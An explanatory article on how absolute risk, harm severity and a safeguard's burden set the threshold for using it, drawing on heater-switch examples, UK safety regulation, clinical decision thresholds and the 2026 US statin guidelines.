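# When to use a cheap safeguard against a rare, severe harm: absolute-risk thresholds in medicine, safety regulation and AI

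## What does it mean to judge a safeguard by absolute risk?

A safeguard is anything people add to an activity to make a harm less likely or less severe, such as a seat belt, a vaccine, a guard on a machine or a filter on an AI system. Many safeguards cost little and seldom do damage themselves. Doctors, engineers and regulators have to decide how likely a harm must be before such a safeguard is worth using. That decision depends on the absolute risk, which is the probability that the harm happens to a given person or system over a stated period. The percentage by which a safeguard cuts a risk is not enough to decide by, though Root and Smeeth (2017) observe in *NNTs and NNHs* that medical studies mostly report ratios of that kind.

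### One switch, two buildings

A hypothetical cut-off switch for electric heaters halves the chance that a heater starts a serious fire. Without the switch, a heater's chance of starting such a fire in a given year is 1 in 100 in a town's old, sawdust-filled joinery workshops and 1 in 1,000,000 in its modern flats.

The relative risk reduction is the fraction of the original risk that the safeguard removes. The absolute risk reduction is the original risk minus the risk that remains. In a workshop, the safeguard lowers the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, an absolute reduction of 1 in 200. In a flat, it lowers the risk from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 2,000,000, an absolute reduction of 1 in 2,000,000. The relative reduction is 50 percent in both places.

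The number needed to treat is how many must receive a safeguard to prevent one harm, calculated as 1 divided by the absolute risk reduction. Laupacis and colleagues introduced the measure to medicine in 1988, according to *Number needed to treat (NNT) in clinical literature*. Preventing one fire in a year takes 200 switches in the workshops and 2,000,000 in the flats. The number also varies with patients' risk in medicine. In Root and Smeeth's example, statins, which lower cholesterol, give a relative risk reduction of about 20 percent, so preventing one heart attack, stroke or similar event means treating 500 low-risk patients or 25 high-risk patients for ten years.

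The number is an average. Among 200 workshops, the town should expect two fires a year without switches and one with them. So if all 200 install switches, 198 owners would have had no fire anyway, one has a fire despite the switch, and one avoids a fire without ever knowing it. The actual counts may differ in any particular year.

The relative figure is still useful. *Relative risk reduction is not enough* (Zaitoon, Abdul-Ghani and DeFronzo, 2026) recommends that trials report both figures, because relative effects usually carry over from one population to another better than absolute effects do. For an individual patient, it recommends applying the relative reduction from the trials to that patient's own starting risk. The figure for the flats was calculated the same way. An experimenter would have to watch about 20 million heaters for a year to see even twenty fires in flats without the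 switch, so in practice the 50 percent would come from the workshops. Applying it to flats assumes that the switch works equally well on whatever starts fires there, and somebody would have to argue for that assumption.

### Severity and burden

The number needed to treat counts all fires equally, however severe they are. Suppose nine fires in ten cost £10,000 each and the tenth destroys the building, costing £1,000,000. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, summed over the ways it can happen. For a workshop heater that is 0.009 × £10,000 plus 0.001 × £1,000,000, or £1,090 a year, and more than nine tenths of it comes from fires that destroy the building. If the switch halves the probability of each kind of fire, it removes £545 of expected harm a year. In a flat, where every probability is ten thousand times smaller, it removes a little over 5 pence a year.

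A fire ten thousand times as destructive would close that gap. If the flats stood beside a chemical store that a fire could set off, the switch might be worth as much there as in a workshop, even though the store would not make a fire more likely. A very improbable disaster can therefore justify a precaution if it would be severe enough.

In everyday language, "risk" can mean either a probability or a probability multiplied by a severity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists both senses. In *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (revised edition, 1992), a guide for the general public, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses "detriment" to mean the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. HSE admits there that adding up deaths, abandoned land and political shock in a single unit begs many questions. Measuring harm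 in pounds, as the example does, hides the same difficulty.

The risk is weighed against the safeguard's burden, which is everything it imposes on the people who bear it, including money, side effects, delay, inconvenience and false alarms. British safety law has long taken this broad view. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still uses a court's formula that weighs risk against sacrifice "in money, time or trouble", quoted in its *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024). Small troubles matter because they fall on everyone who has the safeguard, every time. An AI filter imposes one whenever it blocks a harmless request, which is called a false refusal.

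Side effects are counted separately, using the number needed to harm. This is how many must receive a safeguard for one of them to suffer a given side effect, and *The language of evidence based medicine* gives the calculation as 1 divided by the absolute increase in the risk of that effect. Suppose that each year one switch in 1,000 trips by mistake on a freezing night, causing the pipes to burst. The number needed to harm is 1,000 in both kinds of building, but 1,000 switches in workshops prevent five fires and burst the pipes in one building, while two million switches in flats prevent one fire and burst the pipes in 2,000 homes.

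At £500 a repair, the burst pipes cost 50 pence per switch per year. That is negligible in a workshop, where the switch saves £545, but in a flat it is about nine times the saving. The residents and their landlords would together be worse off installing the switches even if they were free. A "low-cost" safeguard must therefore have a low total burden, not just a low price.

This comparison requires absolute figures, because "halves the risk of fire" and "doubles the risk of burst pipes" can't be weighed against each other without the starting risks. Some drugs involve the same trade-off as the switch. In *Effect Model Law*, Boissel, Kahoul and colleagues (2013) describe heart-rhythm drugs whose benefit grew with a patient's risk of death while the deaths they caused stayed constant. Below a certain risk, the drugs killed more patients than they saved.

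### Whose risk, and over how long?

A figure such as "1 in 100" is meaningless without a period and a population. A workshop heater with a 1 in 100 chance of starting a fire each year has a 9.6 percent chance of starting at least one over ten years, and the switch cuts that to 4.9 percent. The number needed to treat falls from 200 over one year to about 21 over ten, although the switch works no better. Anyone who quotes the 21 should also count ten years of burst pipes. With real treatments, the results of a short trial can't simply be scaled up to a lifetime, as Zaitoon and colleagues warn, because patients' underlying risks change and some stop taking the drug.

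Averaging risk across a population also misleads. If the town has 100 workshops and 9,900 flats, with one heater in each, the average risk is about 1 in 10,000 a year, but no heater in the town has that risk. A council that used the average would expect to install about 20,000 switches for each fire prevented, and might drop the idea. Yet fitting switches only in the workshops would prevent nearly all the fires that switches can prevent, and would take 200 switches for each one. HSE gives the example of hang-gliding, where the risk of death averaged over the whole nation is one in twenty million. HSE calls that number meaningless because the risk that matters is the risk to people who go hang-gliding.

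Repetition turns small risks into large ones. If the chance of harm in one use is p, the chance of getting through that use safely is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n independent uses is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one harm is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

While n times p is small, the result is close to n times p. After that it bends towards certainty. For heaters in flats, counting one heater running for one year as one use, the figures are these:

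| Heater-years | At least one fire, no switch | At least one fire, with switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% | 78% |
| 5,000,000 | 99.3% | 92% |

In the bottom row, the switch halves the expected number of fires across five million heaters, from five to two and a half, but lowers the chance of at least one fire by only seven or eight percentage points. The second figure can make the switch look less effective than it is. When at least one fire is close to certain, the expected number is usually the better guide. The exception is a harm so large that a single occurrence would be a catastrophe, because then people care about the chance of at least one.

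The formula also assumes that each heater catches fire independently of the others. If all the heaters shared a faulty part, fires would come in clusters. For the same average number of fires, the chance of having none would then be higher than the table implies, and the bad years would be much worse.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, applied this arithmetic to American drivers, few of whom then wore belts. They estimated that about one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Over fifty years of driving, at 800 trips a year, those odds grow to about 1 percent for a fatal accident and 33 percent for at least one disabling injury. The team showed 79 people, mostly students, either the single-trip odds or the lifetime odds. Of those who saw the lifetime odds, 39 percent expected to wear a belt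 more often, while only 4 of the 41 who saw the single-trip odds expected any change. This evidence is weakened by the fact that each set of odds came with a statement arguing for or against belts, and nobody checked whether the participants later wore them. Later research does find that people underestimate accumulating risks on average, although some overestimate them, according to *Narrative visualizations*.

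Adding up a risk over many uses does not by itself make a safeguard more worthwhile, because the burden adds up too. Over 40,000 trips, a driver also fastens the belt 40,000 times. If the protection on one trip is worth less than the effort of buckling up, the same is true of all the trips together. The lifetime figure still helps because people tend to wrongly treat a one-in-millions chance as zero. Accumulation changes the balance only where part of the burden comes once, like the price of installing a switch that then works for twenty years.

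### Adding a safeguard and allowing an activity

So far, the only decision has been whether to add the switch to heaters that would be running anyway. Whether to run the heaters at all is a separate decision, with its own level of risk.

For the switch, the relevant level is the action threshold, the absolute risk above which a safeguard's expected benefit exceeds its burden. For the heaters, it is the tolerability limit, the risk above which a regulator refuses to allow the activity, whatever its benefits. *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE's 2001 account of how it makes decisions, bases fixed limits on equity, the principle that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, and bases weighing a measure's benefit against its cost on utility. According to HSE, cost-benefit weighing alone sets no upper bound on the risk anyone may have to bear, while fixed limits alone can lead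 regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases. HSE's framework uses both, with guideline limits on the risk of death of 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them.

Suppose every heater fire kills one person, and the town will spend up to £2,000,000 to prevent one death. A heater in a flat carries a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 a year, a hundred times below the limit for the public, and no regulator would ban it. The switch would still remove a risk of 1 in 2,000,000 a year, which is worth £1 a year to the town. If the burst pipes cost 50 pence a year and the switch 20 pence, it is worth installing. In the workshops, the switch is worth £10,000 a year per heater, so the case for installing it is overwhelming. But it leaves a risk of 1 in 200 a year, five times the limit for workers, so the owners would have to reduce the risk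 further or stop using the heaters.

The answers differ because the decisions compare different things. Permission depends on whether all the remaining risk is within a limit, while the decision about the switch depends only on whether the reduction in risk outweighs the switch's own burden. The warmth of the flats doesn't affect the second decision, since the residents have it with or without the switch, and any warmth lost to mistaken trips already counts as burden. A risk can easily be small enough to live with and still outweigh the burden of reducing it. People treat lightning this way. HSE puts the chance of being killed by it at one in ten million a year, and people ignore it apart from taking a few simple precautions.

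HSE also names a lower line, a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000,000 a year, below which it calls risks "broadly acceptable". The nuclear guide tells regulators that they need not ask employers for further improvement below this line, but the 2001 document says that those responsible must still reduce such risks wherever it is reasonably practicable. ONR now states that the legal duty applies at every level of risk, and that tolerability is a policy for directing the regulator's attention. On that reading, inspectors can stop looking for improvements below the lower line, but the owner of a very safe plant who finds a nearly free improvement should still make it.

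Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, gives another argument against the idea that a risk can be too small to matter, which is that people should judge a risk together with the benefits of the technology that produces it. Even a one-in-a-million risk is not worth accepting from something useless, and a regulator who allows it only because it is small ignores whether there is any benefit.

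## How is the risk threshold for a safeguard calculated?

The heater switch is well worth fitting in a workshop, where the yearly risk of a fire is 1 in 100. In a flat, where the risk is 1 in 1,000,000, its burden outweighs the losses it prevents, at least if fires cost only money. The action threshold lies between those two risks. It depends on the severity of the harm, the share of the risk that the safeguard removes, and the safeguard's burden.

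### The formula

Let p be the absolute risk without the safeguard, S the severity of the harm, r the relative risk reduction, and c the burden on each person or system that has the safeguard. The expected harm without the safeguard is p × S. The safeguard removes a fraction r of that, so its expected benefit is p × r × S. Everyone who has the safeguard bears the burden, including the great majority who would never have come to harm, so c stands alone, without a p. The safeguard is worth using when

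p × r × S > c

Dividing both sides by r × S gives the action threshold:

p* = c / (r × S)

S and c must be in the same unit. Any unit will do, but it is often easiest to set the harm, S, to 1 and express the burden, c, as a fraction of it. p and c must also cover the same period, so a switch that costs £4 and lasts twenty years adds 20 pence a year to the burden.

Suppose S is 1, the safeguard removes 80 percent of the risk (r = 0.8), and the burden is one ten-thousandth as bad as the harm (c = 0.0001). The threshold is then 0.0001 / 0.8 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000. The expected harm removed is eight times the burden for someone with a risk of 1 in 1,000, but less than a tenth of the burden for someone with a risk of 1 in 100,000.

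At a risk of exactly 1 in 8,000, the absolute risk reduction is 0.8 × 1/8,000, or 1 in 10,000, so the number needed to treat is 10,000. That equals S/c, the number of burdens that are together as bad as one harm. This threshold doesn't depend on the relative risk reduction, so the safeguard is worth using as long as fewer than 10,000 people have to use it to prevent one harm.

With the costs given earlier, a heater fire does £109,000 of damage on average. The switch halves the risk of fire and costs 70 pence a year, of which 50 pence is for burst pipes and 20 pence is for the switch itself. The threshold is an annual fire risk of 0.70 / (0.5 × 109,000), or about 1 in 78,000. The risk in workshops is hundreds of times the threshold, while the risk in flats is about a thirteenth of it. If each fire did £2,000,000 of harm instead, because it killed someone, the threshold would fall to about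 1 in 1.4 million, and the risk in flats would be above it too.

The relative risk reduction usually affects the threshold less than people expect. If r in the first example were 0.1, which is poor for any safeguard, the threshold would rise only from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 1,000. Severity and burden can each vary by factors of thousands or millions, so for rare disasters the threshold depends mostly on the ratio between them. A weak safeguard with almost no burden can have a lower threshold than a strong but inconvenient one. But if the burden is greater than r × S, the threshold is above 1, and the safeguard is not worth using even for someone certain to suffer the harm without it.

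When one safeguard is already in place, p for the next one is the risk that remains. Suppose a second safeguard has the same burden as the first and also removes 80 percent of the risk that remains when it is added. It is worth adding only if that remaining risk is above 1 in 8,000, so the original risk must have been above 1 in 1,600. Each further layer requires a higher original risk to justify it, even if its burden is no greater than that of the one before.

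### The threshold as a number of patients

Medical researchers have arrived at the same rule by several routes. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues (2001), in *When should an effective treatment be used?*, started from the number needed to treat. They defined a threshold number, at which the benefit of preventing one event equals the combined side effects of treating that many patients. To calculate it, they multiply the rate of each side effect by how bad it is compared with the event, add up the results, and divide 1 by the total. The minimum event rate, which is their name for the lowest risk that justifies treatment, is then

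1 / (threshold number needed to treat × relative risk reduction)

An imaginary drug gives 1 patient in 100 a rash one-twentieth as bad as the disease, and 1 in 1,000 an ulcer half as bad as the disease. Each side effect contributes 0.0005, for a total of 0.001, and the threshold number is the reciprocal, 1,000. If the drug removes a quarter of the risk, the minimum event rate is 1 / (1,000 × 0.25), or 0.4 percent. The total of 0.001 is the same quantity as c/S, so this calculation gives the same result as c / (r × S). Sinclair and colleagues also derived a longer equation that includes money, which requires putting a price on the event and on every side effect.

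The same rule can be used to infer people's risk threshold from how many patients they would treat to prevent one harm. Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, asked hospital doctors how many patients they would give a blood thinner to prevent one clot in a vein. The median answer was 50. Since the drug prevents about 46 percent of clots, that answer implies a threshold of (1/50) / 0.46, or 4.3 percent, although the paper reports 5.4 percent. In practice, doctors in the same hospital group gave the drug to half of the patients whose risk was 1.25 percent. At that risk, about 174 people must be treated to prevent one clot, more than three times the median answer.

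When a safeguard is very cheap, the formula can give a threshold so low that people distrust it. In *Risk Threshold for Starting Low Dose Aspirin in Pregnancy to Prevent Preeclampsia*, Bartsch, Park and colleagues (2015) applied Sinclair's version to aspirin, which costs about $10 per pregnancy. They valued a year of life in full health at $50,000. If preventing one case gains a twentieth of that year, the threshold number needed to treat is 250. With a relative risk reduction of 30 percent, the drug is worth taking once the risk reaches 1.3 percent. If preventing a case gains about half a year, the threshold falls to 0.13 percent. Bartsch and colleagues called such figures "seemingly too low" and suggested 6 to 10 percent instead.

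Their burden, however, included only the price of the drug. They acknowledged that a woman at low risk might decline it because taking it is a minor inconvenience or because it might have a rare side effect. When the counted burden is close to zero, the threshold depends almost entirely on the burdens left out. On the smaller estimate of the benefit, a threshold of 6 percent implies a burden of 0.06 × 0.3 × $2,500, or $45. After subtracting the drug's price, the inconvenience and unknown risks would have to be as bad as losing $35, which is easy to believe. On the larger estimate, they would have to be as bad as losing nearly $460, which is much harder to believe of a small daily pill.

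Vickers, Kattan and Sargent (2007), in *Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials*, recommend treatment when the absolute risk reduction is larger than T, the harm of the treatment divided by the harm of the event. In the notation used here, T is c/S and the rule is p × r > c/S, but they avoid estimating p and r separately. A doctor can find T by asking the patient how large a risk reduction would leave her undecided about the treatment. If she would be undecided when it lowered her risk of death by 5 percentage points, she is in effect treating death as 20 times worse than the treatment.

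We can also use T to compare whole policies, by counting each treatment as a fraction T of an event. In a hypothetical trial that Vickers and colleagues use, 400 of 1,000 patients die if nobody has chemotherapy and 350 die if everyone does. If doctors treat only the 650 patients whom a statistical model identifies as most likely to benefit, 355 die. At a T of 5 percent, treating everyone has no net benefit, because the 1,000 treatments count as 50 deaths and prevent 50. Treating only the 650 counts as 32.5 deaths and prevents 45, a net benefit equivalent to preventing 12.5 deaths.

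In data from trials of chemotherapy for bowel cancer, patients with a very low T, who would accept chemotherapy for even a small reduction in risk, would on average have been worse off relying on a prediction model to decide whether to have it. A model sometimes misses someone whom treatment would have saved. When the treatment is much less burdensome than the event, one such miss outweighs a great many unnecessary treatments. This is also a reason to give a low-burden safeguard to everyone plausibly above the threshold rather than try to select precisely.

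### Risk of a disease and risk of an event

Doctors are often unsure whether a patient has a disease in the first place. Pauker and Kassirer derived a threshold for that situation in 1975, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the reasoning. Two quantities are needed, both measured in utility, a number for how good an outcome is. B is how much better off a patient with the disease is when treated than when untreated. H is how much worse off a patient without the disease is when treated than when untreated. If the probability of disease is p, treatment gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p. The two sides balance when p × B = (1 − p) × H, so the threshold is

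H / (B + H)

This is the same threshold as before if "having the disease" means being a person who would suffer the harm without the safeguard. Such a person gains r × S on average but still bears the burden, so B = r × S − c. Everyone else only bears the burden, so H = c. The threshold, H / (B + H), is therefore c / (r × S). With the figures from the first example, B is 0.7999 and H is 0.0001, which again gives 1 in 8,000. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* likewise subtracts the cost of treatment from the ill patient's benefit and adds it to the healthy patient's loss.

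People who use the formula sometimes forget to subtract the burden from B. When the burden is small, the mistake is harmless, since it only changes a threshold of 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 8,001. But when the burden is as heavy as half of r × S, the mistake lowers the threshold from 50 percent to 33 percent. The formula c / (r × S) also covers treatments that sometimes fail, because r already includes the chance of failure. Felder and Mayrhofer (2017), in *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic*, instead add that chance to Pauker and Kassirer's formula as a separate term.

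Djulbegovic and colleagues found a more serious error in how people apply the 1975 formula, which is to define the "disease" as the harmful event itself and then multiply by the chance of that event a second time. A disease and the harm it causes usually have separate probabilities. Suppose only heaters with a faulty thermostat start fires, and one in ten of those heaters does so in a given year. If a safeguard is worth using at a fire risk of 1 in 8,000, it is worth using when the chance of a faulty thermostat is 1 in 800. Both thresholds are correct, but the first applies to the chance of a fire and the second to the chance of a faulty thermostat.

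Their example is a blood thinner for people who have already had a clot. In the trial they use, 7.1 percent of patients on a placebo had another clot, compared with 1.3 percent on the drug, a relative risk reduction of 81.2 percent. They put the added risk of major bleeding at 4.8 percent and, to begin with, count a bleed as exactly as bad as a clot. Someone who treats a new clot as the disease, and also uses the 7.1 percent to measure how much harm the disease does, gets this threshold:

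0.048 / (0.812 × 0.071) = 83 percent

Almost nobody has an 83 percent chance of another clot, so on this calculation almost nobody should take the drug. But the chance of a clot is the very probability that the doctor is trying to compare with the threshold, so it can't also appear in the calculation of the threshold. Djulbegovic and colleagues remove it by setting the probability of disease to 1. A patient who has had one clot certainly has the tendency to form clots, and what remains uncertain is whether another will follow. The threshold for that event is

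0.048 / 0.812 = 5.9 percent

The average patient in the trial, at 7.1 percent, is above it and should take the drug.

Double-counting the risk always raises the threshold, most of all when the harm is rare. For example, a person whose risk is 1 in 5,000 should use the safeguard with a threshold of 1 in 8,000. If somebody also includes her risk in the severity, the threshold becomes 0.0001 / (0.8 × 0.0002), or 62.5 percent. The safeguard then wrongly seems worth using only if the harm is more likely than not.

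### When is a test worth its cost?

A doctor can often test before deciding whether to treat. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) showed that this option replaces the single threshold with two. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should test and follow the result.

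The positions of the two thresholds depend on how accurate the test is. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of people with the disease whom it correctly identifies, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. Let t be the burden of the test itself. Compared with doing nothing, testing gains B for each ill person it detects, and costs H for each false alarm and t for everyone. Those balance at

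testing threshold = ((1 − Sp) × H + t) / ((1 − Sp) × H + Se × B)

Compared with treating everyone, testing saves H for each healthy person it clears, but loses B for each ill person it misses and again costs t for everyone. Those balance at

test-treatment threshold = (Sp × H − t) / (Sp × H + (1 − Se) × B)

The range of probabilities in which testing makes sense can be wide if the test is accurate and almost free. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews a South African study that inferred doctors' thresholds from their decisions about imaginary patients with HIV who might have tuberculosis. For an unstable patient in hospital, the treatment threshold was 3.4 percent. With a rapid molecular test available, testing made sense for any probability from 0.08 to 23 percent. Outside such a range, no result would change what the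 doctor should do. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* therefore considers a test unwarranted when a feverish patient's chance of malaria falls outside the range, and it includes the cost of the test when calculating the range's limits.

A costly test narrows the range. The table shows the results of both formulas for the safeguard with a threshold of 1 in 8,000, assuming an inspection that flags 90 percent of the cases that would end in disaster and clears 90 percent of the rest.

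| Cost of the inspection, as a share of the safeguard's burden | Inspect if the risk is above | Use the safeguard without inspecting if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 1 in 72,000 | 1 in 890 |
| 25% | 1 in 20,600 | 1 in 1,230 |
| 50% | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 75% | 1 in 8,470 | 1 in 5,340 |
| 80% or more | Never | 1 in 8,000 |

The two thresholds close in on 1 in 8,000 and meet there when the inspection costs about 80 percent as much as the safeguard. A test has most to offer at that point, because using the safeguard and leaving it off are equally good and any information could tip the decision. Its value there is

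(Se + Sp − 1) × B × H / (B + H)

With B = rS − c and H = c, this comes to (Se + Sp − 1) × c × (1 − p*), which is always less than c, so even a perfect test is worth less than the burden of the safeguard it might make unnecessary. For example, it isn't worth paying an electrician £50 to find out whether a heater needs a switch that costs 70 pence a year. The town should instead fit the switch wherever the estimated risk is above the threshold and leave it out elsewhere. An inspection that cost more than the switch could still be worthwhile if it informed another decision, such as whether to scrap the heater.

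### Assumptions behind the formula

Every version of the formula puts the harm and the burden on one scale, and people disagree about how to weigh one against the other. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that most patients consider a major bleed about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold for the blood thinner from 5.9 to 4.4 percent. Some patients would accept 22 extra bleeds to avoid one clot, which puts their threshold at 0.3 percent. Others would accept no extra bleeding. The same trial results therefore support thresholds twenty times apart. More trials wouldn't resolve this, because these patients disagree about how bad a bleed is, not about how often bleeds happen.

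Including cost also changes the threshold, though by less in this example. For preventing clots in hospital patients, Mittman and colleagues give a threshold of 0.3 percent if cost is ignored and 1.0 percent if the health system will pay up to $100,000 for a year of life in full health. All the patients in their sample were above the lower threshold, but only 30 percent were above the higher one.

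One response is to use two thresholds instead of one, as Quanstrum and Hayward have proposed, according to *Support of personalized medicine through risk-stratified treatment recommendations*. Doctors would recommend treatment above the higher threshold, where it is worthwhile whatever the patient's preferences, and advise against it below the lower one. In between, the decision would depend on the patient's preferences. We can calculate both thresholds by putting the highest and lowest values of c/S that reasonable people hold into the formula.

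The formula also assumes that r is the same at every level of risk. Cook and Sackett, in *The number needed to treat*, state the same condition for their method of applying a trial result to patients with a different starting risk. Researchers usually accept this assumption, but Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, object that it rests on convenience and past data rather than on any theory of how treatments work. They propose a model in which patients at moderate risk gain most and those at low or high risk gain less. The model is a hypothesis to test, so it is no reason to abandon the usual assumption. But a mistake would do most damage at low risk, because trials mostly take place where harms are common, while the threshold for a cheap safeguard lies where they are rare. If a safeguard that removes 80 percent of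 the risk in a trial removed only 20 percent among people at low risk, its threshold would be 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 8,000. The version by Vickers and colleagues still works in that case if someone can estimate the absolute reduction directly.

A constant burden is another simplification. The heart-rhythm drugs mentioned earlier fit it well. In other cases the people most in need of protection also suffer most from the safeguard. Suppose the burden is a fixed amount c plus an amount k × p that grows with the risk. The threshold becomes

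c / (r × S − k)

With c = 0.0001, r × S = 0.8 and k = 0.4, the threshold is 1 in 4,000, twice the original figure. If k is as large as r × S, no risk is high enough to justify the safeguard. When side effects depend on something other than the risk of the harm, it is better to estimate them for each person. Mittman and colleagues did this roughly, by ruling out the blood thinner for the 12.9 percent of patients at high risk of bleeding, whatever their risk of a clot.

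Finally, the formula assumes indifference to risk, meaning that a one-in-a-million chance of a harm counts for exactly a millionth of that harm. A family that would be ruined by losing £1,000,000 can still count that loss as far more than a hundred times worse than losing £10,000, as long as S reflects this. But the formula excludes giving extra weight to a harm because of how it came about, or because someone would later regret the choice. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2015) argues that people routinely give such weight, and it builds regret into the threshold. In its model, a doctor who would regret a missed treatment more than an unnecessary one has a lower threshold than the standard one, and a doctor who would regret the unnecessary treatment more has a higher one.

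De Rooij and colleagues found that calculated thresholds for treating suspected tuberculosis of the lungs were mostly around 2 to 3 percent, while doctors said they would want a probability of 20 to 50 percent before treating. One explanation is that doctors consider a death caused by unnecessary treatment worse than one caused by withholding treatment.

This is probably not the whole explanation. In a study of 28 health workers in Rwanda, the calculated threshold was 2.8 percent and the intuitive one was 52.5 percent. The calculation would produce the intuitive threshold only if the harm of needless treatment, relative to the benefit of treatment, were about 38 times greater than assumed. Including the workers' own estimates of cost and regret raised the threshold only to 11.9 percent, a factor of about five. In a larger study of 242 health professionals in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh,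 the intuitive threshold was 25 percent, but including cost and regret slightly lowered the calculated one, from 2.9 to 2.0 percent. A doctor who really does consider needless treatment 38 times worse than the standard calculation assumes can include that weight in H, where colleagues and patients can question it. But a doctor who sees that weight written down and rejects it has been withholding treatment from people who should have had it.

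## Where has medicine set its thresholds, and why there?

Few medical guidelines include such weights. *Support of personalized medicine through risk-stratified treatment recommendations* surveyed American, Canadian and British guidelines on common chronic diseases in 2011 and found 20 that tied treatment to a patient's calculated risk. Only one of them weighed benefits against harms numerically, and 11 did not clearly refer to harms. Britain's 2006 statin guidance used expert consensus to set its threshold at a ten-year risk of 20 percent.

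When a guideline doesn't explain its threshold, we can work out how burdensome the threshold implies the safeguard is, as with aspirin in pregnancy. If nobody would defend that estimate of the burden, the threshold is in the wrong place.

### Statins and the change of calculator

American doctors decide whether to offer a statin to someone without heart disease based mainly on that person's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. The 2018 US guideline divided this risk into four bands, and its 2026 successor lowered every boundary. *A fibrosis-informed refinement of the intermediate-risk stratum for statin allocation* (Nam, 2026) describes both versions.

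| Band | 2018 | 2026 | Advice in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 5% | Below 3% | Healthy living |
| Borderline | 5% to 7.5% | 3% to 5% | Consider a statin if other factors raise the risk |
| Intermediate | 7.5% to 20% | 5% to 10% | Moderate or high dose, after discussion |
| High | 20% and over | 10% and over | High dose |

The guideline changed its risk calculator at the same time as its bands, so the lower bands may not mean treating people at lower risk. The old calculator, the Pooled Cohort Equations, came from studies of about 25,000 people in earlier decades, and it predicted too many heart attacks and strokes. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* (Murphy, Hershey and colleagues, 2026) compared its predictions with what happened to 6,098 American adults. In every band, the actual number of events was 50 to 64 percent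 of the predicted number. The predictions of the new calculator, PREVENT, which draws on about 3 million people, were within about 20 percent in every band.

Someone whose risk the old calculator estimated at 7.5 percent therefore had a real risk of roughly 4 to 5 percent. The older guideline recommended statins from 7.5 percent and the new one recommends them from 5 percent, so the real-risk threshold has hardly moved and may have risen slightly.

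The two calculators rank people equally well. Given one person who will have a heart attack or stroke and another who won't, each gives the first a higher score about 73 percent of the time. But p in the formula is an actual probability, so using a threshold also requires accurate risk estimates. A calculator that doubled everyone's estimated risk would rank people just as well, but it would lead doctors to prescribe the drug to many people who didn't need it.

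In Murphy and colleagues' study, the change moved 506 people below the statin threshold and 215 above it, reducing the share above it from 55.2 to 50.4 percent. Of those who moved below, 4.9 percent had a heart attack or stroke within ten years, compared with 5.6 percent of those who moved above. Both groups had an actual risk close to 5 percent, so if that is the right threshold, being moved across it made little difference for most of them. Keeping the 7.5 percent threshold with the new calculator would have had a much larger effect. Nam cites a projection that 14.3 million fewer Americans would have taken or qualified for statins, with about 107,000 additional heart attacks and strokes over ten years.

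The full 2026 rules nevertheless make many more people eligible. In *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, Spitz, Metlock and colleagues (2026) applied the 2018 and 2026 rules to a national survey of adults aged 30 to 79. Eligibility rose from 39.8 to 54.3 percent, or by 11.2 million people, and roughly doubled among people under 50. The increase comes from new ways to qualify for a statin, including chronic kidney disease, signs of inflammation in people at borderline risk and, for those aged 30 to 59, a thirty-year risk of 10 percent or more. The ten-year bands can't explain it, because the share of people in the intermediate and high bands fell in this survey too, from 32.7 to 28.6 percent.

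The thirty-year route is in effect a lower threshold. A 10 percent risk over thirty years averages about 3.5 percent a decade, and the patient has to take tablets for thirty years instead of ten. Much of that risk also comes late, when the patient could start treatment anyway. This route is justified alongside a ten-year threshold of 5 percent only if early treatment protects people better than late treatment. The guideline is based on that assumption. Sabouret, Mafrica and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline* that it treats the danger from cholesterol as depending on both its level and how long the arteries are exposed to it.

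### Does 5 percent follow from the benefits and harms?

The best-documented serious harm of statins is diabetes. In the trials that Nam reviews, one extra person developed it for every 255 who took a statin for four years. If cases keep accumulating at that rate, about 1 person in 100 gets diabetes from ten years of treatment. The benefit is a reduction of about a fifth in the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events for each 1 mmol/L by which the drug lowers "bad" (LDL) cholesterol. If a case of diabetes is exactly as bad as a heart attack or stroke, the threshold is

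0.0098 / 0.2 = 4.9 percent

This is almost exactly the American threshold, but the match is probably a coincidence, since most people would presumably prefer diabetes to a stroke. If diabetes is a third as bad as a stroke, the threshold falls to 1.6 percent, and other side effects, cost and the nuisance of a daily tablet have to account for the rest of the 5 percent.

Nam also reports a model in which, at treatment thresholds between 5 and 10 percent, statins prevented 2.3 to 2.9 cardiovascular events for each case of diabetes they caused. For people aged 40 to 50, the ratio was about 1. With a higher estimate of the diabetes risk, the overall ratio fell to between 0.72 and 0.94. These ratios also count the two outcomes equally, so a ratio below 1 doesn't show that statins do more harm than good. At a ratio of 0.72, they still do more good if a case of diabetes is less than 72 percent as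 bad as a cardiovascular event.

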